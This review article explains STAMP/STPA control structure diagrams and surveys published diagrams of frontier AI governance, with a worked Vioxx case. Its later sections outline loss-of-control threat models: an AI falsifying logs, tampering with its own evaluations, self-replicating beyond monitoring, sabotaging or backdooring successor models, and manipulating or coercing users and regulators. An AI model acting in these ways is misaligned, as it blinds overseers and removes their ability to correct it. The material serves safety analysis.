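# Control structure diagrams of frontier AI governance: what has been published and what it shows

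## How to read a control structure diagram

A control structure diagram shows who controls what in a system. Its boxes stand for people, organisations, programs and machines. A downward arrow stands for an order, a rule or a permission, and an upward arrow for information sent back to whoever gave it. Safety engineers have drawn such diagrams for aircraft brakes, air traffic and American drug regulation. Since 2025 a few researchers have drawn them for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that build them), adapting a general diagram of an industry by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT.

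Control structure diagrams are part of a theory of accidents called the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Leveson set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within limits called safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well. Somebody or something has to enforce these constraints, and an accident happens when the enforcement is missing or inadequate. Enforcement can fail because a part breaks or because a working part is used in the wrong circumstances.

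### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The older way to analyse a hazard is to estimate how often each part of a system fails and combine the estimates. This works as long as the parts behave the same way in the system as they do when tested separately. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects cases in which the system failed even though its parts worked. On the Mars Polar Lander, software shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered contact with the ground. The legs produced the same signal when they unfolded, so the engines stopped about 40 metres up. Engineers had expected the false signal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. In Washington State, a car rental firm fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the device disabled them, and they blocked the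 boats until tow trucks came.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this point to AI. Benchmarks and robustness tests measure a model, which is one component, so good scores do not establish that the deployed system is safe. One of their examples is a model that selected high-risk patients for extra care, using past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, likewise stress that an AI can work exactly as it was trained to and still cause a hazard.

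### One control loop

Every control structure diagram consists of loops, and one loop is enough to learn the vocabulary. Suppose a country has a regulator with the power to forbid the release of an AI model until the developer repairs a fault. (The example is invented, and so are its numbers.)

```
                  REGULATOR
    hold order  |           ^  test results,
                v           |  incident reports
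                 AI DEVELOPER
     training,  |           ^  logs,
  access rules  v           |  evaluations
                DEPLOYED MODEL
```

The regulator is the controller and the developer is the controlled process. The hold order is a control action. Test results before release and incident reports after it are feedback. The regulator uses this feedback to form a process model, which is its beliefs about what the AI model can do and how well the safeguards work. It also needs a rule for turning those beliefs into action, such as "hold any model that gives usable help in making a pathogen". Leveson and Thomas call this rule the control algorithm. The developer is also a controller one level down, where the deployed model is the controlled process.

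A loop can go wrong at any of these points. If the regulator tested a version in March and the developer has trained the model further since, the regulator may be reasoning correctly about a version that nobody uses any more. The lander had the same problem, which Thomas (2024) draws as a loop in *STPA Introduction*: a touchdown signal in mid-air (feedback) led the program to register "on the ground" (process model) and switch off the thrusters (control action). Delay can also cause failures. If testing takes six weeks and the developer ships a new version every four, the regulator is always behind, however careful the tests.

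Height on the page indicates authority. An arrow shows that a channel for orders or reports exists or is planned, but not that anyone uses it or obeys the orders. Horizontal arrows show communication between actors when neither controls the other. Arrows can also skip a level, as when pilots bypass the automation and brake by hand.

It can be hard to tell control from influence. A pilot who declares an emergency forces air traffic control to respond but has no authority over it, so Leveson and Thomas count the declaration as feedback. They say control involves a purposeful decision in pursuit of a goal, and usually supervision and authority as well. By that standard, a developer's incident report is feedback even if it sets off an investigation. Lobbying is harder to classify, because it is purposeful but has no authority behind it. Leveson and Thomas think such labelling mistakes rarely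 matter, because the analyst will catch in a later step whatever an earlier one missed. This helps less if a reader has only the diagram and not the rest of the analysis.

### Leveson's diagram of a whole industry

Leveson's general diagram stacks these loops in two side-by-side hierarchies, one for developing a product and one for operating it. In both, the legislature is at the top, followed by regulators and then company management. The development hierarchy ends with the people who design and build the product. The operation hierarchy ends with human operators, the automation they supervise, and the physical process. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly to include insurance, the courts, professional culture and self-interest as well as regulation.

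Engtrø (2022), in *A discussion on the implementation of the Polar Code*, applies the scheme to Arctic shipping. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that makes the rules for ships, takes the legislator's place. Flag states and classification societies audit and certify on the level below. Shipowners and training institutes, with their managers and engineers, come next, followed by the crews. Engtrø explains that there are two columns because safe operation depends on what designers pass to operators, and later designs depend on what operators report back. A reader who follows only the vertical links will miss a failure in this exchange. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes a passage in which Leveson says that STAMP attributes accidents to inadequate control at each level of both hierarchies. With AI, a developer that serves its own model to the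 public belongs in both columns, while a firm that only builds a product on that model belongs mainly in the operating column.

### The four steps of STPA

The diagram is one stage of a longer procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA. (A sister method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis or STECA, starts from a written plan for running a system.)

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and where the system's boundary lies. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. For the invented regulator, one hazard (H-1) might be "a model that gives usable help in making a pathogen is open to the public without a working safeguard". The constraint to enforce is that the system must not enter this state. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing few hazards, seldom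 more than seven to ten, and leaving the word "unsafe" out of them, since the list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The third is to look for circumstances in which each control action would create a hazard. This can happen in four ways, and the hold order can illustrate each.

| How the control action is unsafe | Instance with the hold order |
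|---|---|
| It is missing | The regulator issues no hold when tests show that the model gives usable help in making a pathogen |
| Giving it creates the hazard | The regulator holds an update that repairs a leaking safeguard, so the leaking version stays in service |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The regulator issues the hold after the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it |
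| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The regulator lifts the hold on the developer's promise of a repair, before anyone has tested the repair |

A complete entry names the controller, the kind of fault, the control action, the context and the hazard, as in "Regulator does not issue a hold order when tests show usable help in making a pathogen [H-1]". The context has to describe what is actually true. The regulator's mistaken beliefs belong in the fourth step, where the analyst writes loss scenarios that explain how the hazard could arise. For example, the developer might have sent a summary that left out the failed tests, or the regulator's rule might cover only new models and the developer called this one an update. In other scenarios, the regulator issues the correct order but it has no effect, for example because the developer removes the model from its own app while a cloud partner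 keeps serving it.

STPA considers worst cases, so analysts list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard already guards against it, and they don't assign probabilities. The length of the list therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a system currently is. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They developed the method, and they cite a set of workshop presentations as evidence. Applying STPA to AI raises a further doubt, because control usually depends on the controller having better information than the thing it controls. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their STPA framework would apply to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

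### What a diagram of drug safety brought out

The best worked example of a whole industry concerns the painkiller Vioxx. The drug company Merck introduced it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after a study showed an increased risk of heart attacks (Congressional Research Service, *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*). The death toll is uncertain. *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP* (Couturier, 2010) gives an estimate of 27,000 deaths in the United States, but a newspaper headline cited by Berman (2021) has 27,785 "heart attacks, deaths", so the figure may include survivors. In Senate testimony, David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and strokes, with 30 to 40% of the victims probably dying, which would be roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*).

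*Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, by Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, diagrams the American drug safety system as it stood before later reforms. Congress controls the FDA through its budget and oversight. The FDA controls companies through approvals and warning letters, and doctors control patients' access to drugs by prescribing. Information travels up the diagram when patients tell doctors about side effects and when reports of adverse events go to the FDA. Within the FDA, the office that approves new drugs and the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which monitors drugs already on sale, have separate boxes. Insurers, medical journals, researchers, investors and patient groups have boxes too.

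The team then listed the system's goals and found that somebody was responsible for each. The problems came from how these responsibilities combined. The FDA, the companies and the doctors were all supposed to watch for adverse events, and when each relies on the others, a problem can go unnoticed for a long time. The companies were legally required to report all adverse event information, which also gave them a reason not to run studies that might produce unfavorable results. The surveillance office could only advise, and the FDA did not yet have the authority to change a drug's label without the manufacturer's agreement.

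Feedback on Vioxx was weak and slow. FDA scientists could not rely on the agency's own database of adverse events, so they used records from Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, to establish the link with heart disease. At the time of the withdrawal, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet (2004) quoted an FDA official who conceded that data from drugs on sale never give the certainty of a clinical trial. An FDA advisory panel recommended a warning in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002. The result that ended Vioxx came from a trial Merck was running to win approval for another use, preventing growths in the colon, and not from a monitoring channel. In that trial, 46 patients on the drug had serious clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment, The Pharmaceutical Journal reports. By the time anyone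 acknowledged the first severe side effects, doctors had written millions of prescriptions.

It is unclear how much of this came from the diagram. Leveson and colleagues worked with hindsight, so they could leave out pharmacies and other parts of the system that had played no important role in the decisions. Nobody can know which parts those are before an accident. Experts from the FDA, industry, medicine and universities reviewed the models, but much of the data needed to test them numerically was proprietary or did not exist. The team calls many of its own results unsurprising. The diagram was more useful for judging remedies. A 2007 law strengthened the FDA's powers over labels and gave it more money for surveillance, but much of that money came from fees paid by drug companies, so the FDA's budget depended partly on the firms it monitored. The Institute of Medicine had already advised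 against funding surveillance that way. Leveson and colleagues' larger complaint was that even the Institute's full list of reforms dealt only with the FDA and Congress's control over it, and so left the pressures on doctors and companies largely unchanged. That gap is hard to see without a diagram that includes doctors and companies as well as the FDA.

### Questions to put to any diagram

The first thing to check in a control structure diagram is its boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include the parts that the system's designers have some control over, and those parts differ for a government, a company and an international body. An actor outside the boundary cannot be identified as a missing controller, so two careful diagrams of the same industry can show different gaps.

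The next step is to look for control actions with no feedback. A regulator that sets rules but receives no reports is acting without knowing their effects. It is equally common to check for the opposite fault, where information reaches someone who can do little with it, as with the FDA's surveillance office. It also helps to ask what each arrow is based on, because a legal duty, a contract, a voluntary promise and the analyst's own proposal can all look the same in a diagram.

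Every control structure diagram has a controller at the top with nothing above it. In the Vioxx diagram this is Congress, because the analysts stopped there. If a diagram shows nothing above a company, the reader has to find out whether the analyst left out the regulator or whether no regulator has power over the company.

Delays are the easiest thing to miss, because a static diagram usually doesn't mark them. The reader has to find out separately how long a report takes to arrive, how long the controller takes to decide, and how much harm the process can do in the meantime. An 18-month lag may be tolerable for a drug that a few hundred people take, but it was not for Vioxx, which was much more widely used.

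## Which diagrams exist and what each one covers

Anyone who wants to put these questions to frontier AI has at least four published diagrams to work with. A few searches of preprint servers and the web, up to October 2026, turned up no others. Four is a minimum, since companies and governments can draw such diagrams without publishing them. Many drawings also look similar but do not belong on the list. To belong, a drawing has to meet three conditions:

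- It shows controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive. An organisation chart shows who is in charge but not what they find out, so nobody can check it for missing feedback.
- It concerns frontier or general-purpose AI, meaning how companies build such models, release them or use them in-house. A drawing of one product that happens to contain a language model does not count.
- It has at least one human or institutional level above the model. If software supervises software and no person appears, the drawing may be useful but it isn't about governance.

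### The four diagrams

The oldest diagrams date from June 2025 and appear in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Both depict a scenario from a paper by Korbak and colleagues, in which an AI company uses a language-model agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Mylius studies the danger that the agent sends the company's code to outsiders. One diagram covers the company, and the other covers the software and staff immediately around the agent.

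A year later, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, also drew the inside of a company. Their developer diagram has three controllers: an oversight function for safety and security, a software engineer, and a coding agent that changes the company's own codebase. The same paper contains two other models that a reader could mistake for control structure diagrams. One has the right content but is a 21-row table, which the team compiled from published safety frameworks and laws for a STECA, of who is supposed to control what. The other is a network made with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), where a line means one activity depends on what another produces and doesn't necessarily represent authority.

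The development-and-operation diagram starts much higher up, with society. It appears in *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish and argue. The essay shares its main title with Leveson's book. The essay's author worked on loss-of-control risk at the British government's AI Security Institute in 2024 and now works at the Future of Life Foundation. The diagram is a sketch, described in its caption as "ridiculously simplified", and no STPA accompanies it. It meets the condition about feedback only on a lenient reading. The author describes who controls or oversees whom, and gives logs as an example of how a deployer sees what its agents do, but mostly doesn't state what information each controller gets or should get.

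The political-economy diagram is the largest, covering levels from the "global polity" down to workers and citizens. It appears in *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* (2026), a chapter of a self-published online book. Solid arrows show control actions and dashed arrows show feedback. The chapter carries out a full STPA analysis, with 26 control actions and 65 unsafe control actions. According to *About This Book*, the book grew out of a series of conversations and is "a personal research and documentation project". It also applies systems engineering to religion and political systems. The book has no named author, and nothing suggests that a specialist in STPA or AI policy reviewed it.

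| Diagram and author | Date and status | System boundary | Top and bottom | Controllers | STPA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development-and-operation diagram, *Engineering a Safer World*; author at the Future of Life Foundation | 2026, forum essay | Society, AI companies, the agent and its user | Society (regulators, courts, insurers, public associations); the agent and its user | Six boxes, with no separate count of controllers | No, a sketch |
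| Political-economy diagram, *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*; GitHub account "ccabos" | 2026, self-published chapter | The world's political economy of frontier AI | Global polity; workers, consumers and citizens | 14 kinds, about 25 with their sub-units | Yes |
| Developer diagram, Carlucci and colleagues | June 2026, workshop paper | One generic AI company | Safety and security oversight; company codebase | 3 | Yes, for some of the control actions |
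| Company and agent, Mylius | June 2025, revised in September; preprint | One AI company, with the internet outside | Staff, including the team that can shut the agent down; the agent and the code files it uses | 14 entities, with no separate count of controllers | Yes, with loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions |

The number of controllers is a poor measure of how thorough each diagram is. The political-economy chapter counts Congress, the Treasury and four other American bodies as sub-units of one state. Carlucci and colleagues put all of a company's safety oversight into a single box because, they explain, a full breakdown of monitoring, code review, access control and the rest would be too dense for an exploratory paper. Mylius's list of 14 controllers includes the internet, which he places outside the system, and a team that works only before deployment.

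The diagrams' boundaries matter more. Both STPAs by named researchers cover only the company. The development-and-operation diagram extends to society but has no STPA. Of the four, only the anonymous chapter works through how a regulator's control over an AI developer could fail, and its main subjects are jobs, economic power and rivalry between states. None of the four is a careful analysis, by people with a record in the field, of how a regulator might fail to stop a developer from losing control of its models. Most people would probably expect a diagram of frontier AI governance to serve that purpose.

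Carlucci and colleagues left the regulator out because a company and a society face different losses, and they thought that mixing the two would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. The theft of model weights, for example, is a loss of property for the company and uncontrolled proliferation for everyone else. Mylius suggests that a broader STPA could include senior leadership, regulators, incident-reporting hubs and the firms that supply computing power, so that they know before a serious incident what each of them could do about it.

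The two company diagrams aren't fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius's analysis and thank him for comments, and Mylius thanks John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, for reviewing his paper. This is good for the quality of the work, but the authors learned the method from the same few people and could have missed the same things. The diagrams also don't show real companies. Mylius worked from a hypothetical scenario, while Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a generic developer and warn readers not to assume that any particular firm has these controls.

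### System safety in AI before 2025

Researchers were recommending Leveson's methods for AI several years before anyone published a diagram of frontier AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) traces the recent interest in these methods to Raji and Dobbe in 2020 and to Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, among others. These works applied the methods to AI in general, and other researchers then tried them on particular systems.

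*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023) was one of the first trials. The paper noted that several people had proposed system safety methods for machine learning but that their concrete use remained unexplored. It applied STPA to two machine-learning systems, mainly to find out whether a method built for crashes and explosions could also identify social and ethical risks. In September 2023, Crombie and Byrne's *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* took a language-processing system through the steps from losses to loss scenarios. They work at the Aerospace Corporation, where "mission assurance" means making sure a system does its job.

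*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA into a general guideline for AI called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE has to allow for four difficulties that seldom arise in analyzing brakes or valves: AI systems have opaque internals, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs, and they can cause many kinds of harm. All four are worse for a general-purpose model than for a program with one task, which may help explain why analyses of frontier AI came late.

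The first attempts to diagram frontier AI governance may have been unpublished. The LessWrong essay reports that its author and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a government body, used Leveson's general diagram of an industry as the starting point for some of their risk modelling, and it dates this kind of work there to 2024. Any diagrams they drew are not among the published ones.

Companies could have done the same. Google has published the results of a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made afterwards, and the pilot did not address the dangers of AI. Still, it shows that a company that builds frontier models has had the skills in-house. When Mylius examined the published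 safety frameworks of such companies in 2025, there was no sign of STPA in them. They mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of finding hazards.

In slides for the 2024 MIT workshop on STAMP, Chatzimichailidou (2024) suggested that the EU AI Act could accommodate STPA. She and others had already fitted it into a mandatory risk management process for European railways, and such frameworks leave the choice of technique open. Whether the method works as well for AI as for trains was still an important open question in 2026, according to Kroll and colleagues.

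### Near relatives

The table leaves out the works by Raji and Dobbe, Dobbe alone, and the PHASE team because they deal with AI in general. PHASE is still useful for drawing a new diagram because it is a guide to the procedure.

The hardest decision is whether to include the paper by Barrett and colleagues. They sketch several standard arrangements of control loops, including a stack in which managers, executives and regulators sit above a system that contains AI, but they analyse only a single loop, in which a human controls a process with an AI in it. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. One could argue for including it because the loop has feedback and a human above the AI. However, Barrett and colleagues say that their cases concern a control system with AI as one component, not the general loss of control of frontier AI. Their analysis is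 better described as a template. An analyst who finds a matching loop in a larger diagram can use their table of causes as prompts, for example to ask whether an AI might obey a shutdown order only when the order doesn't interfere with its own goals.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis, and applies STPA to tools of this kind. The controllers are the language model, the software that validates and votes on its output, a gate that controls what may be exported, and an on-call engineer. One hazard the analysis found is a report being emailed while validation errors are still unresolved. This structure comes close to frontier AI governance because it includes a human and a general-purpose model, but it is excluded here because the engineer oversees only one application. The control structures in *Co-constructing sociotechnical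 AI governance* are also excluded because they concern algorithms listed in registers, not frontier models.

Two presentations from the March 2026 MIT workshop also deal with uses of AI. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes a safety supervisor for Amazon's robots. Older machine-safety standards assume that engineers can fully specify a machine's behaviour at design time, but they can't when an AI drives the machine. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) apply STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, to systems that contain AI. They criticise attack tests of generative AI for examining only the model, much as Kroll and colleagues criticise benchmarks, and add that testers seldom connect their findings to real-world harm.

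Other related work uses different methods. Paul Salmon, an Australian human factors researcher, and his colleagues have studied imagined systems run by artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do most of what people can. Their studies cover whole systems, including the people in them, but use techniques other than STAMP. The Social Responsibility Stack (2025) uses ideas from control theory to arrange safeguards in layers. However, it is meant for AI systems of all kinds, and its layers are made up of safeguards rather than actors who give orders and read reports.

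### Where a fifth diagram might be

The best candidate is a Medium post by Elif Ayvali, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis: Uncovering Systemic AI Risks* (2025). Mylius describes it as applying STPA to the broader process of AI development, and Barrett and colleagues cite it alongside his paper as an example of STPA applied to AI. If it includes a diagram with feedback and covers general-purpose models, it belongs in the table. It would be especially useful there because both company diagrams cover agents already deployed, and Mylius explicitly excludes what happens before deployment.

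The MIT workshop is another likely place to find control structure diagrams. Its speakers come from industry and often present work that never becomes a paper, so a search of preprints will miss it. Salmon's group is also worth following because it already models whole systems around an imagined general intelligence and could readily draw their control structures.

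## A diagram from society to the AI agent

The development-and-operation diagram, by Oliver Sourbut, has only six boxes, which makes it the easiest of the four to learn. His LessWrong essay *Engineering a Safer World* follows a talk he gave in Oxford in May 2026, which the agenda in *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* lists under almost the same title. The essay's account of his career matches *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*, a biography from MATS, a research programme he once attended.

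### The six boxes

Sourbut describes these relations between the boxes:

```
  SOCIETY (regulators, courts, insurers, public associations)
                             |
                    COMPANY LEADERSHIP
                      |             |
           RESEARCH AND             DEPLOYMENT AND
            DEVELOPMENT             MONITORING
                      |             |
                           AGENT ------- USER
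```

Society is supposed to control the companies. Company leadership, which may belong to more than one company, oversees two activities. Research and development produces the agent, and deployment and monitoring controls it once it is running. The user can be a person, an organisation or another system, perhaps an automated one.

In Leveson's general diagram, which Sourbut simplified, the legislature has its own row above the regulators, associations, unions, insurers and courts. Sourbut puts all the outside institutions in one box, which hides the relationship between a legislature and its regulators. In Leveson's book, legislation travels down this link, while government reports, hearings, lobbying and news of accidents travel up. Sourbut counts the failure to pass a law as a possible step towards loss of control, but in his diagram that failure would happen inside a single box.

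He also merges Leveson's two company managements into one, which suits a developer that serves its own model. Project management, manufacturing and maintenance have no boxes of their own. A more serious omission is the exchange between the people who build a system and the people who run it. Leveson's developers pass on their operating assumptions, and her operators send back problem reports and requests for changes. For AI, testers might warn that a model misbehaves when it has a certain tool, or the monitoring team might report back that it has done so. Sourbut mentions that developers keep revising a deployed system, but he doesn't say what information they would need to do that.

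Sourbut's version also changes the bottom of the diagram. It stops at the agent, whereas Leveson's operating column runs down to a physical process. An agent that edits code or makes payments is itself a controller, so the diagram would need another level to show what the agent controls.

### Four questions about each controller

Sourbut inspects a controller by asking four questions:

- **Sensing:** what can it observe of the thing it controls?
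- **Understanding:** can it work out what its observations mean and what its options would lead to?
- **Deciding:** does it choose appropriately, given its responsibilities?
- **Acting:** can it do anything that has an effect?

He gives three examples. The first is a company that deploys an agent and depends on logs to see what it is doing. If someone falsifies the logs or tampers with the evaluations, the company can no longer fully see what the agent is doing. If the agent copies itself onto computers elsewhere (rogue replication), the company can't see what the copy does because nobody is logging it.

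His second example is a regulator, which may have good information and strong powers but still fail at understanding or deciding. Sourbut thinks it is quite common for regulators to have too few people to analyse the information they receive or to look ahead. Lobbying may also distort a regulator's picture of the industry, or the industry may capture the regulator and leave it unwilling to use its powers.

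The third example is the public, which can no longer put pressure on a company it considers unsafe if people have lost their economic or political influence. Replication is a problem here too, because a measure that stops one copy of an agent may not affect the others.

These examples cover four of the twelve combinations of three controllers and four questions, and leave the other eight to the reader. The deploying company, for example, could also have genuine logs but nobody who can interpret them (understanding). It could see the danger but keep the agent running because a large customer depends on it (deciding). Or it could order a shutdown that doesn't reach a copy on the customer's own servers (acting).

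The questions differ from Leveson's theory in two ways that may confuse readers. Leveson lists four conditions for control: a goal, a means of acting, a means of observing and a model of the process. Sourbut has no separate question about the goal, which he treats as part of deciding. A separate question would be useful, because a captured regulator may observe, understand and act well in pursuit of the wrong goal. Sourbut also says that a weakness in any of his four capacities looks like a hazard. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, so a weakness such as falsified logs would belong in a loss scenario. Leveson allows analysts to simplify a control structure or study only part of it, provided they identify the system's hazards first. Sourbut doesn't list any hazards, so an analyst can use his questions to find weaknesses but not to tell which ones matter most.

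### How an AI could act on its controllers

Sourbut's main claim is that AI differs from the things safety engineers usually control because a capable agent can act on any level above it. It might do so on someone's instructions or in pursuit of a goal its developers never intended. Analysts must therefore consider security as well as accidents, since some failures may be deliberate.

He therefore describes loss of control as a process. A breach at one level makes further breaches easier, until nobody can recover. The events could be quite ordinary, such as a bad decision to deploy, a court ruling, a law that weakens oversight, or an agent escaping the environment meant to contain it. His examples fit the diagram as follows.

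| Level | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Society: public debate and politics | Propaganda, confusion about what is true, political influence |
| Society: regulators and courts | Lobbying and legal influence |
| Research and development | Sabotage, corrupted training data, hidden backdoors in new models; automation that removes human staff |
| Deployment and monitoring | Copying itself out of the company's systems, or gaining access rights nobody gave it |
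| User | Trickery and coercion |

Company leadership has no row because Sourbut gives it no example of its own. It comes up in his discussion of automated research. Automation leaves fewer people in the process, which means fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny, an effect he considers underdiscussed. A small group is also easier to corrupt or coerce than a large one, and more likely to make a rash decision that nobody corrects.

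Sourbut develops this point in a later post, *the main impact from automated ai production concentration*. When engineers lose their jobs, the company also loses their links to other researchers and to journalists. If it also automates its logging and incident reporting, its board, auditors and regulators may learn less too. This can happen without anyone planning it, because staff are expensive and may slow the work down, and a company that keeps them could fall behind competitors that don't. Sourbut imagines a leader who wants to build a secret loyalty into a product. He estimates that dozens or hundreds of people today have reasonable oversight of a major release, and that several see even a small change. If one person directed an automated workforce, nobody else would be in a position to notice.

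That estimate has no source, and Sourbut calls the outlook very unclear. Automation might make each remaining researcher more productive, which could lead companies to hire more of them for a time. Companies could also assign AI workers to auditing and even whistleblowing, if people had reason to trust them. Leaders might hold back for fear that somebody would then replace or capture them. Government intervention could help or hurt, because a state that forced its way into an automated company might end up with the concentrated power itself.

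The automation example also differs from the rest of the table because the company's managers remove the check themselves when they replace engineers with a model. The model may be doing exactly what they asked, whereas a model that sabotages its successor is acting on its controllers. Defences against a hostile agent, such as tighter access rights, would not help in the automation case, but a rule about how many people must review a release might help.

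Sourbut adds that AI could strengthen the same levels. He suggests tools for public deliberation and forecasting, methods for tracing which AI did what, and assistants that protect users from manipulation. His employer develops such ideas, so he has an interest in the suggestion. The essay gives no evidence that these tools would work.

### Which parts of the argument need the diagram

Much of this could be said without a diagram. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions from a definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Sensing, decision-making and intervention make up their control loop, which can fail through late or distorted information, paralysis, or actions at the wrong time or in the wrong place. They also think that people can lose control gradually, and to AI far less capable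 than a superintelligence. They don't claim that this idea is new, and they discuss earlier work on gradual disempowerment.

Their definition also exposes a limit of Sourbut's diagram, which has the agent at the bottom and so mainly represents control over AI. They observe that most writers on the subject worry about losing control of the AI itself and say less about losing what people want control for, such as a reliable food supply. They argue that people could lose this second kind of control through disruption by AI even if no AI gained control. If every agent stayed within its limits but the economy no longer served most people, the diagram might show nothing wrong. Sourbut's example of a public without economic weight raises this problem, but only as a reason the public could no longer restrain AI.

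A diagram is more useful for following a breach from one level to another. Replication, for example, blinds the deploying company and also weakens society's ability to respond. A list of dangers sorted by type would probably mention replication once, but someone going through the diagram controller by controller meets it twice, as two problems that need different remedies.

The loss of whistleblowers is another case, and Leveson's more detailed diagram shows it better than Sourbut's. She lists certification documents, reports of changes and whistleblowers among the information that reaches regulators from a company. The company writes the first two. If automation removes the third, the regulator may still receive as many reports as before, but all of them will come from the company it is supposed to check. Sourbut's version joins society to company leadership with a single line, so it doesn't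 separate whistleblowers from the company's own reports.

Of Sourbut's claims, the one about vicious cycles depends most on the diagram and is the least developed. He lists ways AI could weaken each level but doesn't trace any of them through a complete cycle. Some of them can be combined into one. For example, an agent might tamper with its own evaluations. Company leaders would see good results and give it more of the research, including preparation of the next evaluations. Fewer people would then check those evaluations, so tampering would become easier. A diagram helps readers find such a cycle and see where someone could interrupt it, for instance by having outside testers report directly to a regulator. It can't show how likely each step is or how fast the cycle would run, and Sourbut offers no cases or measurements that would settle this.

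A convention of control structure diagrams can also hide what worries Sourbut, an AI acting on its controllers. An upward arrow normally means feedback, so a misleading message from an agent looks the same as an honest log. Leveson's diagram even includes lobbying in what flows up to the legislature. To find where an AI could act on its controllers, a reader has to check, for each upward arrow, who produces the information and what they would gain if the controller believed it.

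### Slow regulators and unwilling companies

Sourbut sees a dilemma in two of Leveson's remarks. Leveson writes that government has to step in when companies are unwilling or unable to protect the public, but that it is much better for company management to take responsibility. She also warns that standards can take years to develop and may lag behind the technology. If companies don't act, government may therefore act too late to protect the public. Sourbut thinks the lag is especially serious for AI because the field moves so fast.

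The two remarks conflict less in Leveson's book. She prefers to give companies responsibility because their management directly controls design and operations. A few paragraphs earlier, she recommends a similar remedy for delay. Lower levels get their information sooner, so she would give them responsibility and let them add to the rules from above when technology is changing quickly. Sourbut leaves this remedy out. If it is included, slow standards are a reason to rely more on companies, and the dilemma arises only if the companies can't or won't meet that responsibility.

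The crux is whether that is true of AI companies, which the essay doesn't argue. One reason for doubt, given in Sourbut's later post, is that competition may push companies to remove the employees who provide internal scrutiny. If he is right, Leveson's remedy would give responsibility to a level that is losing its people to automation. Her remedy also requires whoever delegates to specify what the lower level should protect and then check the results. She points out that investigators of three lost spacecraft, including the Mars Polar Lander, partly blamed each loss on a poor transition from close oversight to looser supervision.

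The dilemma also depends on what the government is trying to do. Leveson's remark about delay concerns standards, which are slow to write. An order to withdraw a model could take effect much sooner, if the regulator already had the power to issue it and some early sign of trouble. In her example of drinking water in Ontario, measuring leftover chlorine gives a quick indication of contamination, while analysing water samples takes longer but is more accurate, and she thinks both have their uses. An AI regulator could similarly require prompt notice of incidents to get an early sign of trouble, then follow it with slower, more thorough tests.

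## A diagram of the political economy of frontier AI

Sourbut's diagram has one box for all the institutions outside the AI companies. The political-economy diagram splits that box into governments, investors, suppliers and the public, which makes it the most detailed of the four. It is also the least authoritative, because it is self-published and apparently unreviewed, and its author is known only by the GitHub account name "ccabos".

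The diagram comes from *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, a chapter of the online book *Systems Thinking*. Its author, ccabos, starts from three questions: what AI will do to jobs, whether a few firms will own most of what it produces, and where the rivalry between the United States and China will lead. ccabos complains that essays on these questions usually forecast an outcome without identifying anything that somebody could change, and uses STPA to find such things.

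The analysis has 14 kinds of controller and 26 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in STPA's four ways, which makes 104 combinations to check, and the author lists 65 unsafe control actions. Nine loss scenarios explain how these could lead to harm, and 22 remedies follow (23 in the chapter's summary table). The full list of unsafe control actions is in companion files, and the chapter has no list of losses and hazards, so someone who reads only the chapter can't check the author's statement that the nine scenarios cover every unsafe control action. The book's *STPA Analysis of Religion as a Social System* is easier to check because it includes all 25 unsafe control actions and the hazards they lead to.

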